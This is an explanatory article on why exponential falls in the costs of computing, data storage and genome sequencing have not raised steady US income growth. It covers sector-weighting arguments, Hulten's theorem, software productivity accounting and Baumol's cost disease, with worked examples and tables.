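# Exponential technology trends and steady economic growth

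## Falling technology costs and steady income growth: the facts to be explained

Since the 1940s the cost of computing has fallen by more than a third a year on average. The price of data storage fell about as fast for several decades, and the cost of sequencing (reading out) a human genome has fallen about as fast since 2001. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year since the 1940s, roughly the same rate as before electronic computers existed. Economists disagree about why such rapid technical progress has not changed the growth rate of income, and about whether growth will stay this steady.

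Income per person here means gross domestic product (GDP) per capita, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population.

### Computing

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, compiled the longest cost record for computing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to personal computers, with those of clerks working by hand. One unit of computer power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Nordhaus divided the cost of owning and running each machine by its speed on standard tasks, mostly additions for the early devices and suites of programs for the later ones. At 2006 prices, the cost of a million units of this power fell by a factor of seven trillion,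 from around $500 by hand to about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2006.

Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Until the 1940s calculating machines improved by around 3 percent a year, which Nordhaus thought was probably close to the pace of the economy. Using a statistical test, he dates the break to 1944. The cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 64 percent a year after 1980. The rapid fall began two decades before Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was doubling every year.

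These percentages are logarithmic rates, which compound continuously instead of once a year. The two kinds of rate are nearly equal for small changes, but they differ noticeably for changes as fast as those in computing. For example, a logarithmic fall of 69.3 percent is an ordinary annual fall of 50 percent. In ordinary annual terms, the cost fell by about 31 percent a year up to 1980 and by about 47 percent a year afterwards.

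Economists often quote a later figure from Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which put the average fall in the cost of computing over 1940–2012 at 53 percent a year without stating which kind of rate this was. The cost cannot have fallen by 53 percent each year, because over 72 years that would cut it by a factor of more than 10²³, and the vertical axis of the paper's chart spans only 16 powers of ten. If the rate is logarithmic, like those in the 2007 article, the cost fell by 41 percent a year. If it is instead the yearly growth in the amount of computing that a dollar buys, the cost fell by 35 percent a year. Two things favour this lower figure. The typical costs in the 2007 article for the 1940s and for 2000–2006 imply a fall of about 36 percent a year, and an early draft of that article, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), gave a similar number to the 53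 percent, 55 percent, explicitly as growth in computer power. The two readings imply that the cost halved every 16 to 20 months.

More recent prices follow the same trend. Human Progress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* puts the cost of a gigaflop, the capacity to do a billion arithmetic operations a second, at $18.7 million in 1984, $640 in 2000 and three cents in late 2017. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell 47 percent a year, the same rate Nordhaus found for the period after 1980. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) accounts for newer types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

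### Storage

The figures for storage are rougher. Our World in Data's *The price of computer storage has fallen exponentially since the 1950s* gives the broad trend. The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* reprints a list by Ivan Smith in which the price of a gigabyte falls from $300,000 in 1981 to $10,000 in 1990, $10 in 2000 and $0.10 in 2010, or about 40 percent a year. Such price histories seldom measure what an average buyer paid. For example, Stanford's *Memory Prices*, whose hard-disk series begins in 1956, tracks the lowest listed retail price, without adjusting for inflation.

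After 2010 the fall slowed to 19 percent a year, bringing the price of a gigabyte of hard disk to about two cents by late 2018, according to Human Progress. For later years, the receipts of one hobbyist who buys drives in the November sales provide a small but exact record. In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) reports paying $18.00 a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) in 2018 and $12.50 in 2024, a fall of only 6 percent a year.

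Then prices rose. The 20-terabyte drive that Kretzschmar bought for $249.99 in November 2024 cost $549.99 at the same shop in November 2026. That is $27.50 a terabyte, well above what he had paid per terabyte eight years earlier. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price. The price of DRAM, the chips used as working memory, rose even more. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast in February that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 percent in a single quarter. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that a common 32-gigabyte memory kit cost 363 percent more in September 2026 than a year before.

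The cause was demand from AI data centres, which exceeded what factories could make. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reported that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4 percent larger. Chip makers had not become worse at making memory, so the episode shows that a price can diverge from the underlying technology for years at a time. A doubling of the price sets buyers back by 16 months if prices normally fall 40 percent a year, but by more than a decade if they fall 6 percent a year, as in Kretzschmar's recent receipts.

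### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio publish the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Sequencing a human genome cost $95,263,072 in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022. On average, the cost fell 44 percent a year, halving every 14 months.

The rate of decline varied widely around this average. The cost fell by about 35 percent a year until October 2007. The centres then switched to a new generation of machines, and over the next four years the cost fell from $7.1 million to $7,743, or by more than 80 percent a year. From October 2015 to May 2022 it fell by only about 11 percent a year.

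For most of this period, the institute calculated the cost per genome from the cost of reading a million bases (the chemical letters of DNA). It scaled that cost up to a genome of three billion bases, allowing for the number of times a machine has to read each stretch to get a reliable result. That number was six for the old machines and is 30 for the new ones, which read much shorter fragments. The cost per million bases therefore fell from $5,292 to 0.6 cents, about five times further than the cost per genome. The figures include labour, equipment and overheads, but leave out quality control, the development of new methods and most of the analysis that turns raw sequence into results a doctor or biologist can use.

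The official series ends in 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2026) contained no later figures as of July 2026. Manufacturers quote lower prices. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, gave a price of around $200 a genome, and Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe with Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026) reports that a rival announced a $100 genome in February 2026. Both figures come from sellers and may not include every cost the institute counts.

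### Income per person

Income in the United States has grown much more slowly and steadily. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, plots average income per person since the late nineteenth century against a line that rises by 2.0 percent a year, and the two nearly coincide except during the Great Depression and the Second World War. In a journal article quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones lists electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet as innovations of this period. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Jones writes that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that people are not 100 million times more productive.

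American income growth has been unusually steady. Western Europe and Japan fell behind during the wars, grew much faster than 2 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s as they rebuilt and adopted methods already used in America, and slowed from the 1970s on. Productivity growth has been slower in many countries since the mid-2000s, a slowdown that Coyle and Hampton try to explain. The dates they give do not fit a simple link with the cost of computing, which kept falling at its old pace for another decade. No large rich country has had a lasting rise in growth to match the spread of computers.

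| Series | Period | Average change per year | Halving or doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing | 1940–2012 | −35% to −41% | halves in 16–20 months |
| Price of a gigabyte of storage | 1981–2010 | −40% | halves in 16 months |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | −44% | halves in 14 months |
| US income per person | since 1870 | +2% | doubles in 35 years |

The storage and sequencing figures are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would make both declines a percentage point or two steeper.

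All four series are exponential: each changes by a roughly fixed percentage every year. On a logarithmic scale, each is close to a straight line, and only the slopes differ. Because income grows at a steady rate, it rises by increasing amounts: 2 percent of $4,000 is $80, and 2 percent of $64,000 is $1,280. The gap between the rates is what needs explaining. In the 35 years that income takes to double, a cost that falls by 35 percent a year shrinks by a factor of more than three million.

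Nordhaus's long series shows both the fall in computing costs and the growth in incomes. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell 7.1-trillion-fold relative to other prices and 73-trillion-fold relative to wages. The second figure is about ten times the first because an hour's work could buy about ten times as much by 2006.

### Terms for the argument

A *nominal* figure is in the money of its own time, and a *real* figure is adjusted for inflation. In 1984, a gigaflop cost $18.7 million in nominal terms and $46.4 million in real terms (2018 dollars).

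A *quality-adjusted price* corrects for improvement in the product. If this year's $1,000 laptop is twice as fast as last year's, and buyers care only about speed, the quality-adjusted price has halved even though the price tag is the same. The measured fall in price depends heavily on how quality is measured. Nordhaus timed machines on actual tasks and found much larger price falls than those in official statistics.

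*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves with ten hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour, and could raise that by buying a bigger oven. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, rises when output grows by more than extra labour and capital can account for. If the bakery's hours and equipment both grow by 3 percent and its output grows by 5 percent, TFP has risen by about 2 percent, perhaps because the baker found a better recipe. American statisticians call TFP multifactor productivity.

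A *spending share* is the fraction of total spending, at current prices, that goes to one good or sector. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory chips will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, in part because the chips have become so expensive. A good's spending share can fall when the good gets cheaper. If its price halves and people buy 50 percent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it.

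The *capital share* is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software; the rest goes to workers. Jones's simulations of the American economy start from a capital share of 38.2 percent, so about $38 of every $100 of income goes to owners and $62 to workers.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how readily buyers switch towards whatever becomes cheaper. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities they buy, divided by the percentage change in the relative price. Suppose that computers become 10 percent cheaper relative to everything else. If σ is 1.25, a value Nordhaus uses for illustration, the quantity of computers rises by about 12.5 percent relative to other goods, and spending on them rises by about 2.5 percent relative to other spending. If σ is 0.5, the relative quantity rises by only 5 percent,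 and relative spending falls by about 5 percent. If σ is exactly 1, the rise in quantity offsets the fall in price, and computers' share of spending does not change. The same measure applies to a firm that chooses between machines and workers. In the memory market of 2026, customers paid several times as much for almost the same quantity. This looks like low substitution, but the AI boom was also raising demand, so the figures do not give a clean estimate of σ.

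### The rival explanations

Perhaps the simplest explanation of the gap is that computing, storage and sequencing are too small a part of the economy to affect total growth much. The economist William Baumol pointed to slowly improving sectors, which tend to take a growing share of spending as their relative costs rise. Jones emphasises that production can go no faster than its slowest essential task. Other economists hold that each advance now takes more research and yields less benefit than the one before, and Robert Gordon argues that a decline in fundamental inventions may slow growth further. Some doubt the income figures, because GDP may miss much of what people gain from cheap or free digital goods. The gains may also just be late, since firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology. Some writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect growth to accelerate sharply once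 machines can replace human labour.

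## The view that the improving sectors are too small to matter much

Total growth is a weighted average over everything an economy produces, so even a very fast-improving industry raises it only in proportion to its size. In an economy with $100 of output, computers might account for $3. If computer makers become 20 percent more productive with the same workers and machines, they produce $3.60 of computers at last year's prices. If nothing else changes, total output rises to $100.60, a gain of 0.6 percent, which is the industry's 3 percent share times its 20 percent improvement.

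If the producers of the other $97 improve by only 1.5 percent, they add almost 1.5 points to total growth, more than twice as much as the computer makers. An industry with a 3 percent weight would have to improve by 67 percent every year, without losing any of that weight, to add 2 points a year by itself and so double the growth rate of the United States.

Economists apply the same arithmetic to the inputs to production in growth accounting, weighting each input's growth by its share of total income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that capital input in American business outside farming grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, and labour input by 1.1 percent. Capital receives a little under two-fifths of income, so the two inputs together grew by 1.7 percent. Output grew by 2.6 percent. The difference, 0.8 percentage points after rounding, is growth in TFP.

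### Hulten's theorem and its limit

The right weight is less obvious when industries sell to one another. Consumers buy very few computer chips directly, so a weight based on consumer sales would give chip production almost no importance. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the correct weight is an industry's total sales, including sales to other industries, divided by GDP. If chip sales equal 1 percent of GDP and chip makers become 10 percent more productive, the economy's output rises by about 0.1 percent, regardless of which industries buy the chips.

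The theorem works because prices already contain that information. In a competitive market, the price a computer maker pays for a chip equals the value that one more chip adds to its output. Ten percent more chips, made with the same labour and materials, are therefore worth 10 percent of chip sales, whoever uses them. Hulten's weights add up to more than 100 percent because the value of a chip is counted in the chip maker's sales and again in the price of the computer. This double counting is correct because the chip maker and the computer maker can both improve in the same year, and the customer gains from both.

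The theorem assumes competitive markets, and it is exact only for small changes. As chips become plentiful, one more chip is worth less, and the industry's weight changes with the price. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large changes and finds that the correction can be big. It almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Users of oil had few alternatives, so the price rose steeply as supply fell, and oil's weight rose with it.

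With a product that becomes cheap, the weight can move in either direction, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ). Suppose that a product starts with 3 percent of spending, and that rising productivity cuts its price by 35 percent a year relative to everything else. After ten years it costs about a seventy-fourth of what it did. At the start, the product adds 1.3 points a year to growth. What it adds after ten years depends almost entirely on how readily people substitute towards it:

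| Elasticity of substitution | Weight after ten years | Contribution to growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.2 points a year |
| 1 | 3% | 1.3 points a year |
| 1.25 | 8.3% | 3.6 points a year |

Statisticians can account for changing weights when they measure past growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines different kinds of capital in a chained index, which updates the weights over time instead of applying one year's weights to every year. But a forecaster has only today's weights. According to Baqaee and Farhi, shifts in weight towards slowly improving sectors took 20 percentage points off the total growth of American TFP between 1948 and 2014.

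Several forecasts of the effect of AI rest on this kind of arithmetic. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024). It assumes, roughly, that AI could help with 30 percent of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate a fifth of those, and that doing so cuts their cost by 30 percent. That saves 1.8 percent of all costs, or 0.18 percentage points a year if it takes ten years. Filippucci and his co-authors also tried adding the corrections that Baqaee and Farhi propose, which in most cases were small compared with the basic estimate. But the changes they considered were modest, and the corrections would be larger for a technology that improved a thousandfold.

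### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 Robert Solow, who had pioneered growth accounting three decades earlier, wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for years, yet output per hour grew only 1.4 percent a year between 1974 and 1990. The remark became known as the Solow paradox.

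Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1994 that there was no paradox. They said that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to have much effect, and that people had expected too much of them. They repeated the calculation with newer data in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000).

To find the weight of computers, they had to estimate what computers earn for the firms that own them, which no company reports. They assumed that firms invest until every kind of capital yields the same net return, about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value a year through depreciation and another 34 percent because new machines were getting cheaper, so to be worth buying it had to earn 68 cents a year per dollar of its value. Multiplying such rates by the value of the machines in use gives the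 income from computers, and dividing that by total income gives their share.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income share of computer hardware | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of the hardware stock, per year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution of hardware to output growth, points per year | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of hardware, software and communication equipment | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
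| Growth of output, per year | 3.13% | 2.82% | 4.90% |

In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 17 percent a year. Because computers' share of income was only 1.4 percent, this added a quarter of a percentage point to annual economic growth. The contribution more than doubled in the second half of the decade, mainly because the stock grew twice as fast. The income share also rose, but by less than half a percentage point.

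These figures cover only the gains from using computers, but an economy also gains when its factories become better at making them. Oliner and Sichel estimated this gain from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while the wages and materials that go into chips cost the same, chip makers must be getting more productive to stay in business. Prices are not always a reliable guide to productivity, as the memory market of 2026 shows, so Oliner and Sichel checked whether chip makers had accepted thinner margins. Intel's profit margin had risen, from 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99.

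By this method, TFP in chip making grew by 45 percent a year in the late 1990s. With sales equal to only 0.9 percent of business output, chip makers added 0.41 percentage points a year to the TFP growth of the whole business sector. Computer makers, with a weight of 1.3 percent and TFP growth of 16 percent, added 0.22 percentage points.

Labour productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of this acceleration to information technology, with 0.46 points coming from its use and 0.26 points from better production of computers and the chips inside them. Earlier estimates made with the same method had shown almost no effect up to the early 1990s.

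Other economists got different numbers for hardware in the late 1990s. Karl Whelan's estimate of 0.82 points a year was the highest of those Oliner and Sichel compare, because he assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36 points, partly because they counted the benefits of owning a home as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total. Michael Kiley found a negative contribution. In his model, installing new computers disrupts a firm's work so much that the loss exceeds the output of the machines already in place. Oliner and Sichel thought the model exaggerated this loss, since old systems also need a lot of support.

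Robert Gordon at first credited the whole acceleration in the underlying trend to computer manufacturing, and none to the firms that used computers. After the data were revised, some of the acceleration could have had other causes, but he still attributed much of the faster growth to the business cycle. Oliner and Sichel did not try to separate trend from cycle, so their two-thirds may include some growth that would have faded when the boom ended.

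### Why the weight stays small

In computing, falling prices have offset the growth in quantity, so output can grow by 20 or 30 percent a year without the industry coming to dominate the economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, plot the share of income in American private business that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, a decline of about 1.4 percent a year over 25 years. If the cost of using computers had fallen by, say, 20 percent a year relative to other prices, the amount in use would have had to grow by about 23 percent a year relative to output to produce this decline, which is almost enough to offset the fall in price. Jones and Tonetti attribute the decline to weak links, the tasks that production cannot do without and that improve only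 slowly.

A long official series points to a similarly modest effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* index tracks how much labour productivity has gained from the increase in information processing equipment per hour of work. It rose from 90.2 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, which means that more and better equipment raised output per hour by about 11 percent in 30 years, or 0.34 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of at least several hundred thousand.

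Both series probably leave out much of software. Oliner and Sichel's income shares for hardware and communication equipment in 1996–99 add up to 3.9 percent, close to the level in Jones and Tonetti's chart. Including software would raise the total to 6.3 percent. Businesses have since shifted their spending towards software. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) finds that equipment investment grew more slowly in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, while investment in software and other intellectual property grew much faster. The fall in the share of computers is therefore partly a result of this shift.

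### The case of DNA sequencing

Sequencing is a far smaller industry than computing. Illumina's worldwide sales have recently been between $4 billion and $5 billion a year. No official figure exists for total spending on sequencing. If it is four times Illumina's sales, to allow for rival manufacturers and for laboratory staff and overheads, it comes to about $18 billion a year, or 0.015 percent of a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion.

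The cost of a genome fell by an average of 44 percent a year, which is a logarithmic rate of 58 percent. Multiplying that rate by the weight gives a contribution to world growth of less than 0.01 percentage points a year. At the slower pace since 2015, the contribution is about 0.002 points. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate of spending were wrong by a factor of five.

Even much wider use would not make sequencing a large industry at current prices. If every American had a genome sequenced every year at Illumina's price of $200, the bill would be about $68 billion, or 0.2 percent of American GDP. One million genomes would have cost $95 trillion at 2001 prices, about three times the country's present GDP, compared with $562 million at the 2022 cost. Nobody would have bought a million genomes at the old price, so valuing them at that price would greatly exaggerate what people have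 gained, which is why statisticians keep updating the weights.

### Gains among users

The main objection to the small-sector view is that an industry can matter through what its customers do with its products. If DNA sequencing led to a cure for cancer, few people would judge its importance by the revenue of sequencing laboratories. Growth accounting captures part of this effect, because it counts the use of a technology separately from its production. A country that imports all its computers gets no productivity growth from making them, but its offices still become more productive by using them.

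The published version of the article on AI and innovation, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), applies this to software. American labour productivity grew by 2 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, and the article attributes half of that to making and using software. The detailed figures are in the *Supplemental Appendix to AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2026):

| | Weight | Growth per year | Contribution to labour productivity growth |
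|---|---|---|---|
| Making software, 2012–17 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 0.13 points |
| Using software, 2012–17 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.29 points |
| Making software, 2017–24 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 0.35 points |
| Using software, 2017–24 | 6.9% | 9.8% | 0.67 points |

Growth here means TFP growth for software makers and growth in software capital per hour worked for software users. Using software contributed about twice as much as making it. The weights also rose, unlike the share of information technology in Jones and Tonetti's chart. Software already provided about half of labour productivity growth in 2012–17, but total growth was much lower then, at 0.8 percent a year.

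Estimates of software's size depend on what is counted as software. Jones puts it at about 2 percent of GDP, based on the publishing industries, which include software publishers. Bontadini and colleagues add cloud computing, data storage and computer systems design. They also count software research and development as software capital. This research made up nearly 45 percent of all research that American businesses funded in 2022. The Bontadini figures also include some newspapers and magazines, because official statistics group these with software publishers.

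Many of the gains from using software also stayed within the software industries, which use a lot of it themselves. These industries account for 0.24 of the 0.67 points. The rest of the economy, more than nine-tenths of the total, added 0.43 points by using more software. That is still a large effect, but smaller than the 0.59 points from the software industries' own production and use. The split is uncertain because firms increasingly rent their software and computing power over the internet. A later draft, *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), points out that official statistics treat much of this spending as a running cost of the customer, so some capital used by other industries appears to belong to software companies.

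It is harder to accept the article's claim that these gains are evidence that AI is already raising productivity. In 2022, American companies spent about eight times as much of their own money on software research as on AI research, so most of what the article measures is ordinary software. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who credits the latest gains to better use of existing capital.

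An industry's contribution to productivity growth depends on more than its size. Bontadini and colleagues showed in a 2025 draft that the software industries of ten European Union countries had about the same weight in 2015–19 as those of the United States. Yet making and using software added about 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the European countries, against 0.47 in the United States. European firms built up software more slowly, and measured productivity in the European software industries hardly grew.

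The draft also adapts a long-run formula from work by the economist Nicholas Oulton. When software producers improve faster than the rest of the economy, software gets cheaper, firms install more of it, and part of the extra output goes into further investment. Suppose the industry's weight and its income share are both 6 percent, its productivity grows 5 points a year faster than elsewhere, and workers receive 62 percent of income. Better production adds 6 percent of 5 points, or 0.30 points a year. The extra software adds 0.30 divided by the labour share of 0.62, or 0.48 points. The total is 0.78 points, as much as simple weighting would give for an industry that made up nearly 16 percent of the economy. With similar assumptions, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could eventually raise American labour productivity growth by up to one point a year.

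Earlier technologies took much longer to reach such a size. In 1760–1800, steam engine production accounted for 0.2 percent of the British economy, and income from the engines was 0.1 percent of the country's total. Making and using them added about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even in 1830–60, as railways spread across the country, steam added only 0.29 points a year. Computing and software have had a greater effect than steam did at a comparable age, so their modest effect on total growth does not mean they have failed.

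### What size can explain

The small weight of computers is a good answer to Solow for the years up to the early 1990s, but a weaker one for the years since, when information technology has at times provided half or more of labour productivity growth. The sector's size still limits how much it can add. Even in the late 1990s, when chip makers were improving by 45 percent a year, making and using information technology together added about 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth, and that pace did not last.

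The calculation also takes the weights as given, although they depend on how buyers respond to falling prices. If firms and households had spent a steadily larger share of their income on computing as it became cheaper, as in the last row of the first table above, the industry would not have stayed small. Its small size is partly a result of limited substitution, so it cannot fully explain steady growth.

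The view also does not account for what happened in the rest of the economy. American income per person grew at about 2 percent a year before there was any software. If software now provides half of labour productivity growth, other sources must provide less than they once did. From 2017 to 2024, TFP in American business outside farming grew by 0.9 percent a year, and the software industries contributed 0.35 points of that. The remaining 94 percent of the business sector improved by only about 0.6 percent a year.

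## The view that slow sectors absorb a growing share of spending: Baumol's cost disease

A half-hour string quartet takes two hours of labour, half an hour from each of four musicians, just as it did in the eighteenth century. Factories now make most goods with a small fraction of the labour they once needed, and wages have risen with productivity. Musicians' pay had to rise too, because otherwise few people would choose to become musicians. Concerts have therefore become far more expensive relative to factory goods, even though musicians are no less efficient than before.

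Economists call this rise in the relative cost of slowly improving sectors the cost disease, or the Baumol effect. Baumol (1967) set out the theory in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. He used a horn quintet as the example, and his main aim was to explain why American cities were short of money. Cities spent most of their budgets on schools, police, hospitals and social services, which needed about as many hours of work as ever. The theory also implies that if slow sectors take a growing share of spending across the whole economy, they get a growing weight in total growth.

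Baumol distinguished fast sectors from slow ones by the role labour plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner neither know nor care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing those hours. But people judge the quality of teaching partly by how much labour it involves, for example by class size. Baumol called manufacturing and similar activities progressive, and economists now usually call activities like teaching stagnant. He saw the distinction as a matter of degree, since even a lecturer becomes more productive by flying to California instead of taking the train.

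### Baumol's model

The model has two sectors, and labour is the only input. In the stagnant sector, each worker always produces the same amount, *a*. In the progressive sector, each worker produces *b* at the start, and this amount grows at a fixed rate *r*. Wages are equal in the two sectors and rise at the rate *r*, in step with productivity in the progressive sector. With *L*₁ workers in the stagnant sector and *L*₂ in the progressive one, outputs and wages at time *t* are:

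*Y*₁ = *aL*₁

*Y*₂ = *bL*₂eʳᵗ

*W* = *W*₀eʳᵗ

The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker. In the progressive sector this is *W*₀/*b*, which never changes, because productivity rises as fast as wages. In the stagnant sector it is *W*₀eʳᵗ/*a*, which rises without limit. If *r* is 2 percent, the cost of a concert doubles every 35 years relative to that of a factory good. This pace doesn't depend on how fast wages grow, as long as they stay equal in the two sectors.

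The effect on employment depends on how buyers respond to prices. If they keep spending the same fraction of their money on each sector, no workers move between sectors. The stagnant sector then produces as much as before while the progressive sector produces more every year, so concerts' share of total output shrinks toward zero. If buyers respond more strongly to price, the stagnant activity's output falls. Baumol thought this had already happened to large stately houses, which needed many servants, and that it might happen to fine restaurants.

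Baumol expected the opposite in education and retailing, where people keep buying as costs rise. To see where this could lead, he assumed that the two outputs stay in a fixed ratio, perhaps with the help of subsidies. Both must then grow at a common rate, *g*. The stagnant sector can grow only by adding workers, so its workforce has to grow at the rate *g*. The progressive sector gains *r* from productivity, so its workforce shrinks at the rate *r* − *g*. If the total workforce, *L*, is constant, the workers that one sector gains are those the other loses:

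*gL*₁ = (*r* − *g*)*L*₂, and therefore *g* = *r* × *L*₂/*L*

The economy's growth rate is the progressive sector's productivity growth rate, *r*, multiplied by that sector's share of the workforce. As workers move to the stagnant sector, that share falls and the economy grows more slowly. At time *t*, the economy's growth rate is *r*/(1 + *K*eʳᵗ), where *K* is the initial number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker. This rate approaches zero as *t* increases.

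If *r* is 5 percent and each sector starts with half the workers, growth begins at 2.5 percent a year and falls to 0.4 percent after 50 years. Output keeps rising toward a ceiling of twice its starting level, because the stagnant sector can at most double its workforce.

### How fast the shares shift

Baumol's fixed ratio is an extreme case, in which buyers do not respond to prices at all. The general rule uses the elasticity of substitution, σ. When productivity grows faster in one sector than in another and wages are equal, the faster sector's relative price falls by the difference between the two growth rates. Its relative quantity rises by σ times that difference. Spending is price times quantity, so:

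growth of (fast sector's share ÷ slow sector's share) = (σ − 1) × (fast productivity growth − slow productivity growth)

In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (2004), the economists Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides derive this rule for any number of sectors and show that workers move between consumer industries in the same proportions as spending. If σ is 1, prices change but no workers move. If it is below 1, workers move to the slow sectors. If it is above 1, they move to the fast sectors and growth speeds up. Forecasts of an economic singularity depend on this last case.

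In an example with σ of 0.5, two sectors each start with half of spending, and productivity grows 5 percent a year in one and not at all in the other. The ratio of the fast sector's share to the slow sector's falls by 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 percent a year. After 50 years it has dropped from 1 to 0.29, leaving the fast sector with about 22 percent of spending. Total growth is that share times 5 percent, so it has fallen from 2.5 percent a year to about 1.1 percent.

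| Elasticity of substitution | Growth at the start | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Baumol's fixed ratio) | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

People in this economy are still much better off. With σ at 0.5, after 50 years they consume more than five times as much of the fast sector's output and about 55 percent more of the slow sector's. An hour's wage buys as much of the slow service as it did at the start, and 12 times as many factory goods. In his later writings, Baumol stressed that if productivity rises in most sectors and falls in none, society can afford more of everything, including health care and education. The difficulty is often political, because when taxes pay for a service that takes up a growing share of spending, they must take a growing share of income, and voters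 may refuse even though they could afford it.

The rule leaves out the effect of rising income on shares. As people get richer, they may spend a larger fraction of their income on medical care or restaurant meals, whatever the price. Baumol mentioned this effect, which can move workers into stagnant sectors even if σ is 1 or higher.

### The size of the drag in the United States

Nordhaus (2006; journal version 2008) tested the theory in *Baumol's Diseases* by comparing productivity growth in American industries between 1948 and 2001 with changes in their prices, output and employment. The relative prices of stagnant industries clearly rose. Their output fell relative to that of other industries, so Baumol's fixed ratio did not hold, but their share of total spending rose. The rule predicts this combination if σ lies between zero and one. Outside manufacturing, progressive industries also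 tended to add hours and jobs more slowly than stagnant ones.

Nordhaus measured the drag on total productivity growth by holding each industry's growth rate fixed and comparing the total under the industry mix at the start of the period with the total under the mix at the end. The drag was between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

*Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) gives a newer, lower estimate. It uses data on 63 industries from 1949 to 2019 to compare actual growth with what growth would have been if each industry's weight had stayed at its 1948–52 average. With those fixed weights, TFP would have grown by 0.81 percent a year instead of 0.57 percent, and by 2019 it would have been 18 percent higher than it was. Labour productivity would have grown by 1.67 percent a year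 instead of 1.51 percent.

| | Drag on TFP growth, points per year | Drag on labour productivity growth, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 1959–69 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1969–79 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 1979–89 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1989–99 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 2009–19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Whole period | 0.24 | 0.16 |

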